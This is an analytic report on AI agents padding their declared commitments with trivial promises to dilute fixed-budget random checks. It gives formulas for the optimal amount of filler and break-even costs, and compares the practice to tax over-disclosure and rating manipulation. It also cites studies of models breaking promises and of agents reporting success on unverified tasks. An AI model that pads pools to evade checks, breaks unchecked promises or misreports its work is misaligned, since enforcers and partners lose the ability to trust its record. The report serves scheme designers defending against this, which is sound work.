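# Padding the pool of declared commitments to avoid random checks, and how to prevent it

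## How random checks on declared commitments work, and where padding enters

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or a company over days or months. It might order goods, write code, answer mail or deal with other agents. Wherever an agent lists its own promises and someone else checks a few of them at random, the agent can try to avoid the checks by padding the list with promises so easy that it can hardly fail to keep them. The checks are then less likely to fall on the promises it means to break.

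A *commitment* is a stated promise to do a specified thing by a specified time, which someone can later judge kept or broken. Agents that deal with one another over many periods build up a record of commitments, and their partners use it to decide how far to trust them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, similarly defines reputation as the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Agents already appeal to such histories. In *SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, two agents were bargaining over places in a queue. One reminded the other of a mutual commitment from the previous round, pointed out that it was now following through, and asked for two things in return.

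A good record is worth money to an agent, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats it as a kind of capital. In the paper's model, others entrust more business to an agent as its record improves and as the evidence behind that record grows. The agent can work honestly, which takes effort and preserves the record, or it can cheat once, keep part of the value entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Reputation deters cheating only if the resulting loss outweighs the gain. This assumes that cheating damages the record, which for many promises happens only if somebody checks.

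Language models do break promises when nothing enforces them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a publicly announced move in one of six simple games, then let each model choose its real move in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Each game lasted a single round, the experimenters had assigned the announcements, and breaking a promise had no consequences beyond the game's payoffs. The figure is therefore a baseline for unenforced promises and a poor forecast of how agents with a reputation to lose would behave.

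### Why a plain score favours easy promises

The simplest score for a record is the share of promises kept. Commits.to, a promise tracker for people, uses a version of it. Daniel Reeves, a cofounder of the goal-tracking company Beeminder, began the project in 2017 by making it a rule to log a promise, with a deadline, whenever he told someone "I will", however casually. In a talk in September 2018, he gave his reliability as 96.879%, based on 391 commitments, 11 of them overdue. Another 7 did not count because they were not yet due. A late promise earns partial credit: 99.9% if it is minutes late, 99% for hours, 90% for days, 50% for weeks, 10% for months and 1% for years.

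The specification that Beeminder (2017) published gives the calculation as code. For each promise that is due or done, the program adds the credit to a running total and adds exactly 1 to the count. With credits c₁ to cₙ for n promises, the result is

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

Every promise counts the same. The data fields for a promise cover its text, owner, dates and the number of clicks on its link, but not its difficulty or its *stake*, the money or reputation that the promiser puts at risk. The document mentions weighting only among its ideas for later, where promises would fade by 6% a year as they age, losing half their weight in about twelve years.

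If an agent has a score s over n promises, keeping one more raises the score by (1 − s)/(n + 1), however easy or hard that promise is. Reeves's score of 96.879% reflects about 12.2 promises' worth of lost credit. Keeping about 220 extra promises as easy as "I will open my mail today" would have raised it to 98%, and about 830 would have raised it to 99%. At his average of just over five promises a week, 830 would have taken him three years, but a software agent could write them in minutes. In October 2017, Reeves remarked on the Beeminder blog that, with over 100 commitments logged, his reliability would stay above 99% even if he failed to finish building the whole system, which he had promised to do by January.

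Proposals for scoring AI agents have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), a draft standard from a vendor of agent marketplaces, multiplies an agent's success rate by a factor that grows with its number of transactions. In the draft's example, an agent with 38 successes in 40 payment transactions earns 456 of a possible 600 points for them. Ten more successful transactions of any size would raise that to 576. Stone lists cherry-picking easy tasks and building volume with low-value transactions as known attacks.

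Padding the pool with easy promises matters because evidence from games suggests that reliability on easy promises may not carry over to hard ones. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often language models broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. A Llama model broke 10.1% on average in a game about sharing a common resource, and 98.6% in El Farol, where players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded.

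### Assigning tasks at random

An obvious fix is for the *enforcer*, meaning whoever runs the checks and applies the penalties, to assign tasks at random and score the agent on those, instead of letting the agent choose its own promises. The agent then could not pick easy tasks, so its score would be a fair estimate of how it does on the enforcer's own mix of tasks.

In practice, random assignment often fails as a repair, partly because agents specialise. Delegation involves matching a task to an agent that can do it, according to Tomašev and colleagues, and random assignment skips this step. If a translation agent fails at bookkeeping, an observer learns something about the assignment but very little about whether the agent keeps its commitments.

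Commitments also come out of real dealings. An agent promises to pay a supplier by Friday because it has just bought something from that supplier, and no enforcer could have assigned that promise at random. An artificial task might be easier to assign, but the promise to the supplier is worth checking because the agent could keep the money by breaking it, and an artificial task would lack that incentive.

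Participants may also drop out if they are given tasks they did not choose. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a workplace trial whose organisers feared this, so they asked each volunteer to state a preference for a document task or a data task and mostly followed it. The data task attracted an unusually high share of technical and data professionals, which may explain why even its control group scored well. The organisers had considered random assignment and said they would use it in a larger trial. The volunteers were human staff, so they are only an analogy for software agents, but an agent's owner can also withdraw the agent from a scheme.

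### Declaring, drawing and checking

In a hybrid scheme, the agent chooses its own promises, and a random draw determines which ones are checked. The scheme has five steps, which repeat every period.

1. **Declare.** The agent enters its commitments in a register, each with a task and a deadline and, in some schemes, a stake. All the commitments it has entered for the period make up its *declared pool*.
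2. **Close.** At a set time the enforcer closes the pool. From then on the agent can add, change or withdraw nothing.
3. **Draw.** After the deadlines have passed, the enforcer draws k commitments at random, with equal chances. The number k is the *check budget*, the number of checks the enforcer can afford in a period.
4. **Check.** The enforcer examines the evidence on each drawn commitment and judges whether the agent kept it.
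5. **Penalise.** For every broken commitment that comes to light, the agent loses money or reputation points, and the failure goes on its record.

The enforcer needs to check because the agent's own report is unreliable. In the model of long-lived personal agents in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), an agent that earns a bonus for success reports success on every task that nobody verifies, whether or not it succeeded.

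The order of the steps matters as much as the randomness. If an agent knew the draw before its deadlines, it could keep the drawn commitments and break others, and if it could edit the pool after the draw, it could remove any that would make it look bad. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol designed to prevent such editing in audits of private data such as secret test questions. The data holder first sends a digital fingerprint of every item to several independent servers. After that, a public source of randomness that neither the holder nor the auditor controls produces the value that determines the sample.

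The holder must also get only one draw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 10% of the list. With a single draw, the holder has a 35% chance of escaping detection. If the holder can secretly register five versions of the list and publish only the luckiest draw, the chance rises to 88%. An honest NoCherry server therefore accepts only one list under any agreed name.

*An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (2020) contains a scheme even closer to the five steps, because its number of checks is fixed. A country supplies the full list of its firms. The country and an outside verifier then generate random numbers together, so that neither can steer the result, and remove k firms from the list one at a time for verification.

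### The gap that remains

These precautions protect the draw, but the party under inspection still writes the list. Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only the items the holder has committed, and that some outside procedure has to establish whether those are the right items. They are concerned with items the holder leaves out. An agent can also leave out a promise, but the partner it made the promise to usually knows about it and can insist that the pool include it.

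Adding commitments to the pool is harder to object to. A commitment is *risky* if the agent is tempted to break it or may well fail to keep it, and *filler* if keeping it takes almost no effort and shows almost nothing. *Padding* means adding filler to the declared pool so that the enforcer draws the risky commitments less often. For example, an agent might promise to post an automatic status message every hour, and then post it. The agent hasn't lied or broken a promise, and no partner has lost anything. The draw is also fair, because every entry in the padded pool has the same chance of being picked.

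Whether filler protects risky commitments depends on how the enforcer sets the number of checks. NoCherry samples a share of the list, so at a rate of 10% a single bad item has about a one-in-ten chance of selection however long the list is. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for verifying that a provider has run a neural network correctly, audits each claim with a set probability and charges users fees to cover the audits, so the money for checks grows with the number of claims. An enforcer with a fixed budget can pay for only k checks per period, so if the agent doubles its pool, the *selection probability* of each commitment (its chance of being drawn) falls by half. Switching to a fixed share would restore the old probability, but an agent that made its pool ten times larger would then force the enforcer to run ten times as many checks, most of them on filler.

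### Score inflation and dilution

Filler can inflate an agent's score and dilute the checks, and a scheme can suffer from either effect without the other. Suppose an agent has 20 real commitments, 4 of them risky, and breaks only those 4. It then adds 80 filler commitments and keeps them all. Even if every breach were detected, its share of kept promises would rise from 80% to 96%. This is *score inflation*. Every entry in the record is true, but the record as a whole is misleading. The filler also cuts the chance that the enforcer checks any given risky commitment to a fifth of what it was. This is *dilution*, and it can put false entries in the record, because an unchecked breach can be recorded as a promise kept.

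Inflation and dilution need different remedies. Giving filler no weight in the score prevents inflation, but dilution continues as long as filler takes up places in the draw. In schemes where breaches come to light without a draw, for instance because a supplier complains whenever a payment is late, filler can raise the score without hiding any breaches. Padding works through dilution, so an agent has reason to pad even when doing so doesn't change its score.

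A long list of small promises does not show that an agent is padding. The rule behind commits.to was to log every "I will", down to sending someone photographs, so anyone who follows it honestly will log hundreds of trivial entries. Even deliberate filler can have an innocent purpose. Some users set themselves a weekly quota of fulfilled promises, and Beeminder's specification suggests that they keep a few in reserve by promising a friend things they "could do any time". It also says this "may be cheating" for anyone who means to log only natural promises. These users had no checks to escape, because commits.to runs on an honour system.

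No published experiment appears to have let an agent pad a declared pool to escape random checks. The promise-breaking study by Shi and colleagues is related but did not test padding, because the experimenters assigned the announcements and the models had no list to fill. Evidence on padding has to come mostly from older settings where one party writes the list and another inspects part of it, such as arms inspection and tax disclosure.

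## Calculating how far padding lowers the chance of a check, and when it pays

With no experiment to go by, the designer of a scheme has to calculate the effect of padding. This requires the size of the pool, the number of checks, the agent's gain from a breach, its loss if the enforcer finds the breach, and what it gives up to add each piece of filler.

### The chance of a check

Suppose the closed pool holds M commitments and the enforcer draws k of them, with equal chances and never the same one twice. The selection probability of any one commitment is then

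selection probability = k/M.

In the dilution formula, a commitment's chance of being checked is the number of checks divided by the size of the pool. With two checks, that chance is 20% in a pool of 10 and 5% in a pool of 40.

An agent with several risky commitments may care more about the chance that the draw misses all of them. Call their number R. The first draw misses them with probability (M − R)/M. If it does, M − 1 commitments remain, R of them still risky, so the second draw misses with probability (M − R − 1)/(M − 1). Multiplying over all k draws gives the exact result:

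P(no risky commitment drawn) = (M − R)/M × (M − R − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − R − k + 1)/(M − k + 1).

Karamuk and colleagues use the same expression, written with binomial coefficients, for their audits of private data.

The earlier agent has 20 real commitments and breaks 4 of them. If the enforcer checks two commitments at random, the probability that it misses all four breaches is 16/20 × 15/19, or 63%. After the agent adds 80 filler commitments, that probability rises to 96/100 × 95/99, or 92%. The padding therefore lowers the enforcer's chance of finding at least one breach from 37% to 8%.

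The same arithmetic applies to arms inspection. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, examines how inspectors could look for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink constellation. He models inspection as random sampling without replacement. If inspectors sample a fraction f of the satellites, and detect a warhead on an inspected satellite with probability κ, their chance of finding at least one of D warheads is approximately 1 − (1 − κf)^D when f is small. A 10% sample with κ = 0.9 gives a country that hides five warheads about a 37% risk of discovery. Huber thinks that may be enough to deter it, and he notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on the same result.

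The inspectors check a tenth of the fleet, or 785 satellites. If they could do no more inspections than that and the operator launched another 7,852 empty satellites, the fraction checked, f, would fall to 5% and the risk of discovery to about 21%. Satellites are expensive, so an operator is unlikely to do this, but an agent may be able to add easy promises with almost no effort.

### When breaking a commitment pays

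A small example will serve from here on. An agent has declared ten commitments, and the enforcer can afford two checks.

- One commitment is risky. Its stake is 40 points, and the agent gains 10 points by breaking it. If the enforcer catches the breach, the agent loses 100 points in total, counting the stake, any other penalty and the business that a damaged record costs it.
- The other nine are ordinary. Each has a stake of 10 points, and the agent has no wish to break them.

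When every commitment has the same chance of being drawn, the risky one is no more likely to be drawn than any other, despite its higher stakes.

Two assumptions keep the algebra short. Checks are perfect, so the enforcer recognises every breach it draws, and the agent keeps its gain even when the enforcer catches it. Write g for the gain and L for the total loss. An agent that cares only about its average result then expects

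g − (k/M) × L

from breaking the commitment, compared with zero from keeping it. The checks deter the breach as long as

k/M ≥ g/L,

taking an agent that is indifferent to be honest. In the example, k/M is 2/10 and g/L is 10/100. The agent would gain 10 points and lose 20 on average, so it keeps its promise.

Turned round, the condition gives the pool size at which deterrence fails. Breaking pays once

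M > kL/g,

which in the example is 2 × 100/10 = 20. Ten filler commitments bring the agent exactly to indifference, and an eleventh makes the breach profitable, if filler is free. The enforcer's two checks, the penalty and the temptation are all the same as before.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same payoff to study benefit fraud. In its model, an agency pays people according to what they report about themselves and audits some of the reports. A liar expects the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. When the audit budget is fixed, the audit probability for a given kind of report is the number of audits assigned to that kind divided by the number of such reports, as in the dilution formula. Everyone claims the highest category in at least one equilibrium if the budget is no more than the number of people times the extra payment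 for claiming the highest category over the one below, divided by the penalty. The budget needed to prevent this therefore grows with the number of claimants. With an extra payment of 10 and a penalty of 100, a programme with 100 claimants needs more than 10 audits, and one with 200 claimants needs more than 20.

The threshold depends on how much a caught agent loses and how reliably checks detect breaches. If the agent must also hand back its gain, the loss rises from 100 to 110 and the threshold from 20 to 22. Karamuk and colleagues assume this version and write the condition as p ≥ G/(G + R), where p is the selection probability, G the gain and R the sanction imposed in addition to returning the gain. (R here is not the number of risky commitments.) At a sampling rate of 10%, the sanction must be at least nine times the gain, and at 5% at least nineteen times. Imperfect checks lower the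 threshold. If the enforcer recognises only 90% of the breaches it draws, the threshold falls from 20 to 18.

The loss L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because much of it may be future business. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) models a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to whichever agent claims to value it most. The planner cannot take the resource back, but it audits the winner with a fixed probability p and permanently excludes anyone it catches exaggerating. A single allocation is worth at most 1, so an agent does better to be honest whenever p times its expected future benefit is at least 1. That benefit shrinks towards the last round, so the threat of exclusion weakens. The threat is similarly weak for an agent whose owner plans to retire it next month. If such an agent would lose only 60 points in the running example,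 the threshold falls to 12, and three filler commitments are enough to make the breach worthwhile. If it would lose less than 50, the breach is worthwhile without padding.

### The cost of filler

Even a trivial promise takes some effort to write, keep and document, and a scheme can also charge an entry fee. Without that effort or a fee, an agent could add filler until the chance of a check was as close to zero as it liked. Calculations of deterrence often leave such effort out. Sanchirico (2004), in *Detection Avoidance*, objected that the theory of law enforcement gives the state's detection efforts a decisive role but largely ignores what offenders do to avoid detection.

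Let each filler commitment cost the agent c points, and let N be the size of the pool before padding. An agent that pads the pool to M and then breaks its risky commitment expects a profit of

g − kL/M − c(M − N).

The second term is the expected loss from a check, and the third is the total loss from adding filler. Each additional piece of filler reduces the expected loss from a check by less than the one before. Going from 10 commitments to 11 cuts it by 1.82 points, going from 44 to 45 cuts it by 0.101, and going from 45 to 46 cuts it by 0.097. If adding each piece of filler loses the agent 0.1 points, the agent should therefore stop at 45 commitments.

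Calculus gives the general rule. Profit is highest where the saving from a slightly larger pool, kL/M², equals its cost, c. The best pool size is therefore

M* = √(kL/c).

At this size the expected loss kL/M* and the quantity cM* both equal √(kLc), and the profit becomes

best profit = g − 2√(kLc) + cN.

This holds when M* is larger than N, which in the example means a filler cost below 2 points. Above that, even the first piece of filler loses more points than it saves. Here are the results for the running example, rounded to whole commitments:

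| Cost of one filler commitment | Filler added | Chance that the risky commitment is checked | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 437 | 0.4% | 9.12 |
| 0.01 | 131 | 1.4% | 7.27 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 4.4% | 2.06 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 6.3% | −0.65 |

At a cost of 0.1 the agent comes out about 2.1 points ahead, and at 0.2 it would lose about 0.65 and does better to keep its promise. In between is a *break-even cost*, at which the best possible padding earns exactly nothing. Setting the best profit to zero and solving for c gives

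break-even c = [(√(kL) − √(kL − gN))/N]².

In the example, this is [(√200 − √100)/10]², or about 0.17 points. The formula holds only if kL is at least gN, which is the deterrence condition for the original pool. Otherwise, the agent profits from the breach without any filler.

A filler cost of only 0.17 per piece can prevent padding, even when the gain is 10, because the agent needs so much filler. The first ten pieces only bring it to indifference, and it must then add more to recover their cost. At the break-even cost, its best plan is to add 24 pieces, which cost about 4.1 points in total and leave an expected loss of 5.9 from being checked. Together these cancel the gain. A designer can therefore expect an agent with one temptation to add either no filler or a lot of it.

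#### Several risky commitments

The sums change when an agent has more than one commitment it would like to break, because one block of filler shelters them all. Suppose R commitments in the original pool are risky, each with the same g and L, and the agent breaks every one of them. Its expected profit is

Rg − RkL/M − c(M − N).

With R risky commitments, the gains and expected losses are R times as large, but the cost of filler is unchanged. The best pool size becomes √(RkL/c), and the break-even cost is exactly R times what it was with one risky commitment. If four of the ten commitments in the example were risky, padding would be profitable at any filler cost below about 0.69, instead of 0.17. At a cost of 0.1, the agent would add 79 pieces of filler and expect a profit of about 23 points, eleven times what it could make from one risky commitment.

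This assumes that the agent loses 100 points for every breach the enforcer finds. Some schemes may instead impose a single loss however many breaches are found, for instance by expelling the agent. The expected loss is then L times the chance that the enforcer finds at least one breach, which is given by the exact formula above. That chance is at most Rk/M, so the expected loss is at most RkL/M, and a single loss makes cheating on several commitments even more attractive.

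The break-even cost therefore depends on the agent's whole pool. An enforcer that estimates it from the largest temptation alone will set it too low for an agent with many temptations.

#### Agents that fail by accident

An agent may also pad without planning to break any promises. Some of its promises may be hard to keep, and the enforcer may be unable to tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. Suppose the agent in the example intends to keep its difficult promise but fails 30% of the time. Its expected loss in the original pool is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6 points. Adding 15 filler commitments at 0.1 points each lowers that expected loss to 2.4 points. Including the 1.5 points for filler, the agent's total expected loss is 3.9 points, which is 2.1 less than without padding.

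For this agent, padding can pay from the first piece of filler, which saves about 0.55 points. The agent therefore starts to pad whenever adding that piece loses it fewer points than that. The deliberate cheat's break-even point is only about a third as high. An agent that has tried to keep every promise may thus pad its pool as insurance, and a designer who treats padding as proof of intended cheating will accuse some agents wrongly. Padding still does the same damage to the checks, because it lowers the risk of detection, which also gives this agent a reason to try harder.

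#### Filler that earns credit

The formula so far treats each piece of filler only as a loss of c to the agent. In a scheme that rewards kept promises, each piece may also add some value b to the agent's record, which makes the net loss c − b. If b is at least as large as c, every extra commitment lowers the risk of a check at no net loss to the agent. The formula then has no best pool size, and only the effort of typing limits padding.

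Whether b stays that high depends on the score. If the score is simply the share of promises kept, the credit for each added promise shrinks as the list grows, until adding another is no longer worthwhile. Under a score that rewards volume, like Stone's, padding can remain worthwhile for longer. While it does, even agents with nothing to hide have a reason to pad. As their pools grow, each promise becomes less likely to be checked, so if they are later tempted to break one, the checks may no longer deter them.

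### A fixed budget and a fixed rate

Many audit models have a fixed budget but no padding problem, because no single person can raise M. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) consider an agency that can audit at most B people who report facts about themselves to qualify for a benefit. Where everyone above a set score qualifies, they show that the incentive to lie is lowest when the agency audits each suspicious report with probability B/G, or with certainty if B exceeds G, where G is the number of suspicious reports. A report is suspicious if the person could have gained by lying. As in a padded pool, more suspicious reports lower the chance that each is audited, but each person submits only one report, so a liar cannot enlarge G to protect himself.

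Drawing from one common pool takes a scheme part of the way towards that position. If ten agents like the one in the example have 100 commitments among them and face 20 checks, the selection probability is still 20%. A single agent that wants to make its breach profitable must now push the common pool past 200, which takes more than 100 pieces of filler, and its break-even cost falls to about 0.017, a tenth of what it was. But its filler also lowers the chance of a check for the other nine. If all ten share the padding, which one owner running them all could easily arrange, the break-even cost returns to 0.17.

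Estornell and colleagues add that an agency should never audit a report that is certain to be true. Applied to commitments, this rule would exclude filler from the random draw, since an agent gains nothing by breaking a filler commitment. But the enforcer would first have to recognise the filler, and even in their model, finding the reports that are certain to be true is computationally hard in general.

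#### Proof of Sampling

An enforcer can instead fix the chance of checking each commitment and let the number of checks vary with the number of commitments. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) does this for a market in which independent servers run AI models for paying users. A server might secretly run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the user paid for. In the paper's protocol for this market, a randomly chosen server answers each user's request. With a set probability p, the protocol then picks a second server at random to run the same request. If the answers match, both servers receive the normal reward. If they differ, the other servers in the network vote on who was at fault, and the culprit pays a penalty. The method depends on two honest runs giving identical answers, so the protocol fixes the random seed and the form of arithmetic.

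Let C be the cost of running the model, R the reward for an answer and S the penalty. Let r be the largest share of the network that a dishonest server and its accomplices control. A server that skips the work saves C. It comes to grief if the protocol orders a second run, which has probability p, and the second server isn't an accomplice, which has probability 1 − r. It then forgoes R and pays S. Honesty is the better choice when the expected loss exceeds the saving:

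p > C / [(1 − r)(R + S)].

This is the deterrence condition from the running example, with the saving C in place of g, the sum R + S in place of L, and an added factor 1 − r to allow for checks that fail because the checker is in on the fraud. Zhang and Wang assume R = 1.2C, S = 150C and r = 10%, and find that checking 0.735% of requests is enough. The rate is so low because the loss is about 151 times the gain. In the running example, the loss is only ten times the gain, so the enforcer would need to check at least 10%.

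Proof of Sampling has no declared pool, because the server doesn't choose its own tasks. More importantly, the chance that a request is checked doesn't depend on the number of other requests. Even if a server somehow brought in a thousand easy requests, the one it meant to cheat on would still be checked with probability p.

#### The enforcer's bill

A fixed rate has the same effect in the running example. If the enforcer checks each commitment with a 20% probability, the agent loses 20 points on average for breaking the risky one, whether the pool holds 10 commitments or 10,000. Karamuk and colleagues calculate similarly steady detection rates. A 10% sample includes at least one of ten bad items 67.0% of the time in a list of 100, and 65.1% of the time in a list of 10,000.

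This steadiness requires the enforcer to make more checks as the pool grows. Dai and colleagues write that under fixed-rate auditing, the expected number of audits over T rounds is pT. The planner sets the number of rounds in their model, but the agent controls the size of a declared pool, so 35 pieces of filler raise the expected number of checks in the example from 2 to 9. If the enforcer loses 5 points per check, each piece of filler takes 0.1 points from the agent and, on average, 1 point from the enforcer. The agent gains nothing directly from the extra checks, but a hostile agent could use them to wear the enforcer down.

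A real enforcer has limited money and time, so a fixed checking rate becomes a fixed budget once the pool is large enough. If K is the most checks the enforcer can carry out in a period, the selection probability is p until the pool size M reaches K/p, and K/M beyond that. Suppose the enforcer in the example checks 20% of commitments and can carry out at most 10 checks. Filler then doesn't lower the chance of a check until the pool exceeds 50, and breaking the risky commitment pays only when the pool exceeds 100. The break-even cost of filler falls from 0.17 to about 0.026 per piece. This spare capacity costs the enforcer little while agents behave, since an ordinary pool of ten requires only two checks. It would deter an agent whose filler costs 0.1 per piece, but an agent whose filler costs 0.01 per piece would add about 306 pieces and still expect a profit of 3.8 points.

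## Whether agents pad in practice, and how to recognise a padded pool

Even where padding would benefit an agent, the agent might not think of it or might not bother. The closest evidence comes from companies and individuals who had to report their own dealings to an overstretched tax office. Research on software agents shows how easily they can acquire a good record and how readily they break promises, but it has not yet tested agents that had the opportunity to pad.

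### Tax shelters and the flood of disclosures

An abusive tax shelter is a strategy that fits the wording of the tax law but produces a benefit Congress never intended. It can look like an ordinary business deal on a tax return, so since 2000 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has required taxpayers to report any transaction with certain features typical of shelters. The rules covered strategies that the IRS had publicly named as abusive, anything "substantially similar" to them, deals whose adviser promised to refund the fee if the tax benefit failed, and very large losses (Blank, 2009, *Overcoming Overdisclosure*).

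The taxpayer described each transaction on a form and sent it to the Office of Tax Shelter Analysis, whose staff decided which transactions deserved investigation. A corporation that failed to report one of the named strategies faced a $200,000 penalty, even if it owed no extra tax. It faced no penalty for reporting too much and could file as many forms as it liked.

Before Congress introduced these penalties in 2004, the IRS often received only hundreds of statements a year from the whole country. By 2007, the number had grown by more than 7,300%, according to an official of the Ogden office. New York State, which collects copies of the federal forms, received over 28,000 for the tax years 2005 and 2006. An IRS advisory council reported in 2006 that unprocessed statements were sitting in stacks in Ogden.

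The number of statements grew by 7,300%, to 74 times what it had been. The office's staff used their judgement to decide which statements to pursue, often after asking the taxpayer further questions, so the dilution formula doesn't apply directly. If they had instead drawn a fixed number at random, each statement's chance of selection would have fallen to about 1/74 of what it was. But the office's capacity was still fixed, which makes extra entries useful to someone with something to hide.

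Many of the statements described harmless business. In 2002 the IRS named a strategy that used a type of swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments. It meant an artificial version, but taxpayers also reported ordinary swaps. By the time the IRS exempted ordinary swaps nearly four years later, it had received tens of thousands of unnecessary statements, and more arrived after the exemption.

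#### Caution and concealment

Blank attributes the excess reports to two kinds of taxpayer. Cautious taxpayers reported harmless deals because they feared the penalty for leaving something out. The rules were broad, official explanations came late, and filing an extra form was an easy way to avoid that risk. Aggressive taxpayers had to report a real shelter to avoid the penalty, but they could hide it among reports of innocent deals.

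He gives the example of a tax director who buys a shelter from an accountant, who promises to refund half the fee if the IRS rejects it. The refund clause makes the shelter reportable. Since almost any professional advice might lead to a refund if it turned out badly, the director can justify reporting a string of ordinary deals as well. Reporting the shelter also starts a time limit, and the IRS may lose the right to challenge it in as little as three years, so the director also wins if the IRS is just too slow to act.

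There is much better evidence that people over-report out of caution than that they do it to conceal something. Officials complained publicly about the flood of filings, and lawyers openly discussed reporting whenever a client was in doubt. Blank's argument for concealment is based on incentives, and the tax director he describes is invented. He concedes that nobody may know exactly why people kept reporting exempt swaps. Filing statistics probably wouldn't settle the question, because an aggressive filer who imitates cautious ones submits the same forms they do.

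Blank counts a statement as over-disclosure only if the IRS cannot easily tell that it is harmless. Staff can set aside a bundle of old annual reports at a glance, so it would not hide a tax shelter. Filler in a random draw works even if the enforcer can see at once that it is trivial. Drawing an hourly status message still uses up one of the k checks, unless the enforcer removed it from the pool beforehand. In this respect, padding a declared pool is easier than hiding a tax shelter from the IRS.

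He proposes three changes:

- When the IRS names a new abusive strategy, it would also publish an "angel list" of similar but harmless transactions that nobody needs to report.
- Anyone who reported a transaction on the list anyway would pay a fine, unless the IRS had given written permission first. The model is California's charge for non-emergency calls to 911, which starts with a warning and rises to $250.
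- Companies would attach any description of the deal that they had already written for their directors or investors. At present the taxpayer writes the description for the IRS and can slant it or bury the point in detail.

Aggressive filers could also use an angel list to learn which harmless transactions make good camouflage. Blank accepts this objection and relies on the fine to address it.

#### What has changed since 2009

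Two years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the same system and worried mostly about the opposite problem. Its report *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011) found that the IRS could not be sure the Ogden office was receiving every statement it should, and did not verify that the statements it received were complete.

The IRS has since acted on most of the recommendations. In February 2013 it began regularly matching records to find filers who had attached the form to their tax return but not sent it to Ogden. It also set up a procedure for following up incomplete forms. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's suggestion of a penalty for certain promoters who are slow to hand over lists of their investors. None of the recommendations deals with unnecessary statements, and the progress notes don't record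 whether the number of such statements has fallen.

An enforcer of agents' commitments could easily repeat this history by punishing agents for leaving promises out of the pool. Honest agents would then declare even trivial ones as a precaution, and their long lists would make a padded list look normal.

### Buying a good record cheaply

Online markets offer more direct evidence that people collect easy successes on purpose. On eBay, a positive rating from a new buyer traditionally added one point to the seller's feedback score, whatever the item's price. *Reputation in Online Auctions* (Brown and Morgan, 2006) describes sellers who offered trivial items, such as electronic booklets, for as little as a penny, mainly to gain positive feedback.

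AI agents now have a comparable system. ERC-8004, launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is a standard for registering agents and publishing ratings of them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. An agent's owner and operator can't rate it from their own accounts, but any other account can, including a second one opened by the owner. Reviewers don't have to show that they have dealt with the agent, and depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

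Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and customers trust only agents with an average of at least τ. If 100 is the highest possible rating, the number of top ratings needed to reach the threshold is

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with 4 ratings averaging 88 needs 4 × 2/10, or 0.8, extra ratings of 100 to bring its average to 90, so one is enough. An agent with 40 ratings and the same average needs eight. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to the ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, and found that the median agent on each of the three chains could reach 90 with one more top rating.

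The median transaction fee for a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, or 259 times the fee for a rating. The researchers calculated these figures from fees and didn't buy any ratings to test them. If declaring a commitment cost as little as a rating on Base, and one point were worth a dollar, filler would cost about a sixtieth of the break-even amount in the running example.

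The ratings also contain signs of manipulation. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base, and without those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on that chain would have no valid rating. A shared source of funds suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

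Cheap registration also attracted bulk registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and 53% of all agents there never received a link to a description. Some owners may have been reserving names for later use, and some platforms register agents on behalf of their users. An open register with a tiny fee is still likely to fill up with near-empty entries, whether or not anyone is trying to escape a check.

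The eBay sellers and the suspicious ERC-8004 reviewers were inflating scores. They could not have been diluting checks, because neither system draws a fixed number of transactions for inspection. Their behaviour does suggest that participants will produce many easy successes when each one costs almost nothing, which is one part of padding.

### What language-model agents do with promises

To hide a breach by padding a pool, a language-model agent must be willing to break a promise and must prepare for the breach in advance. The study by Shi and colleagues mainly gives evidence about willingness. Its nine models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers put each model in groups of three to five players, asked it five times what it would do in each situation, and took the most common answer. The average rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small Alibaba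 model, to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Models broke their commitments 72.9% of the time when they could profit without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when they could profit at the group's expense. An agent like this would often be inclined to break a commitment if it could hide the breach.

Shi and colleagues also had another model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. Most showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A model that overlooks its own promise has no reason to pad the pool to hide breaking it. However, the models were asked only for brief reasoning, so some may have noticed the promise without mentioning it.

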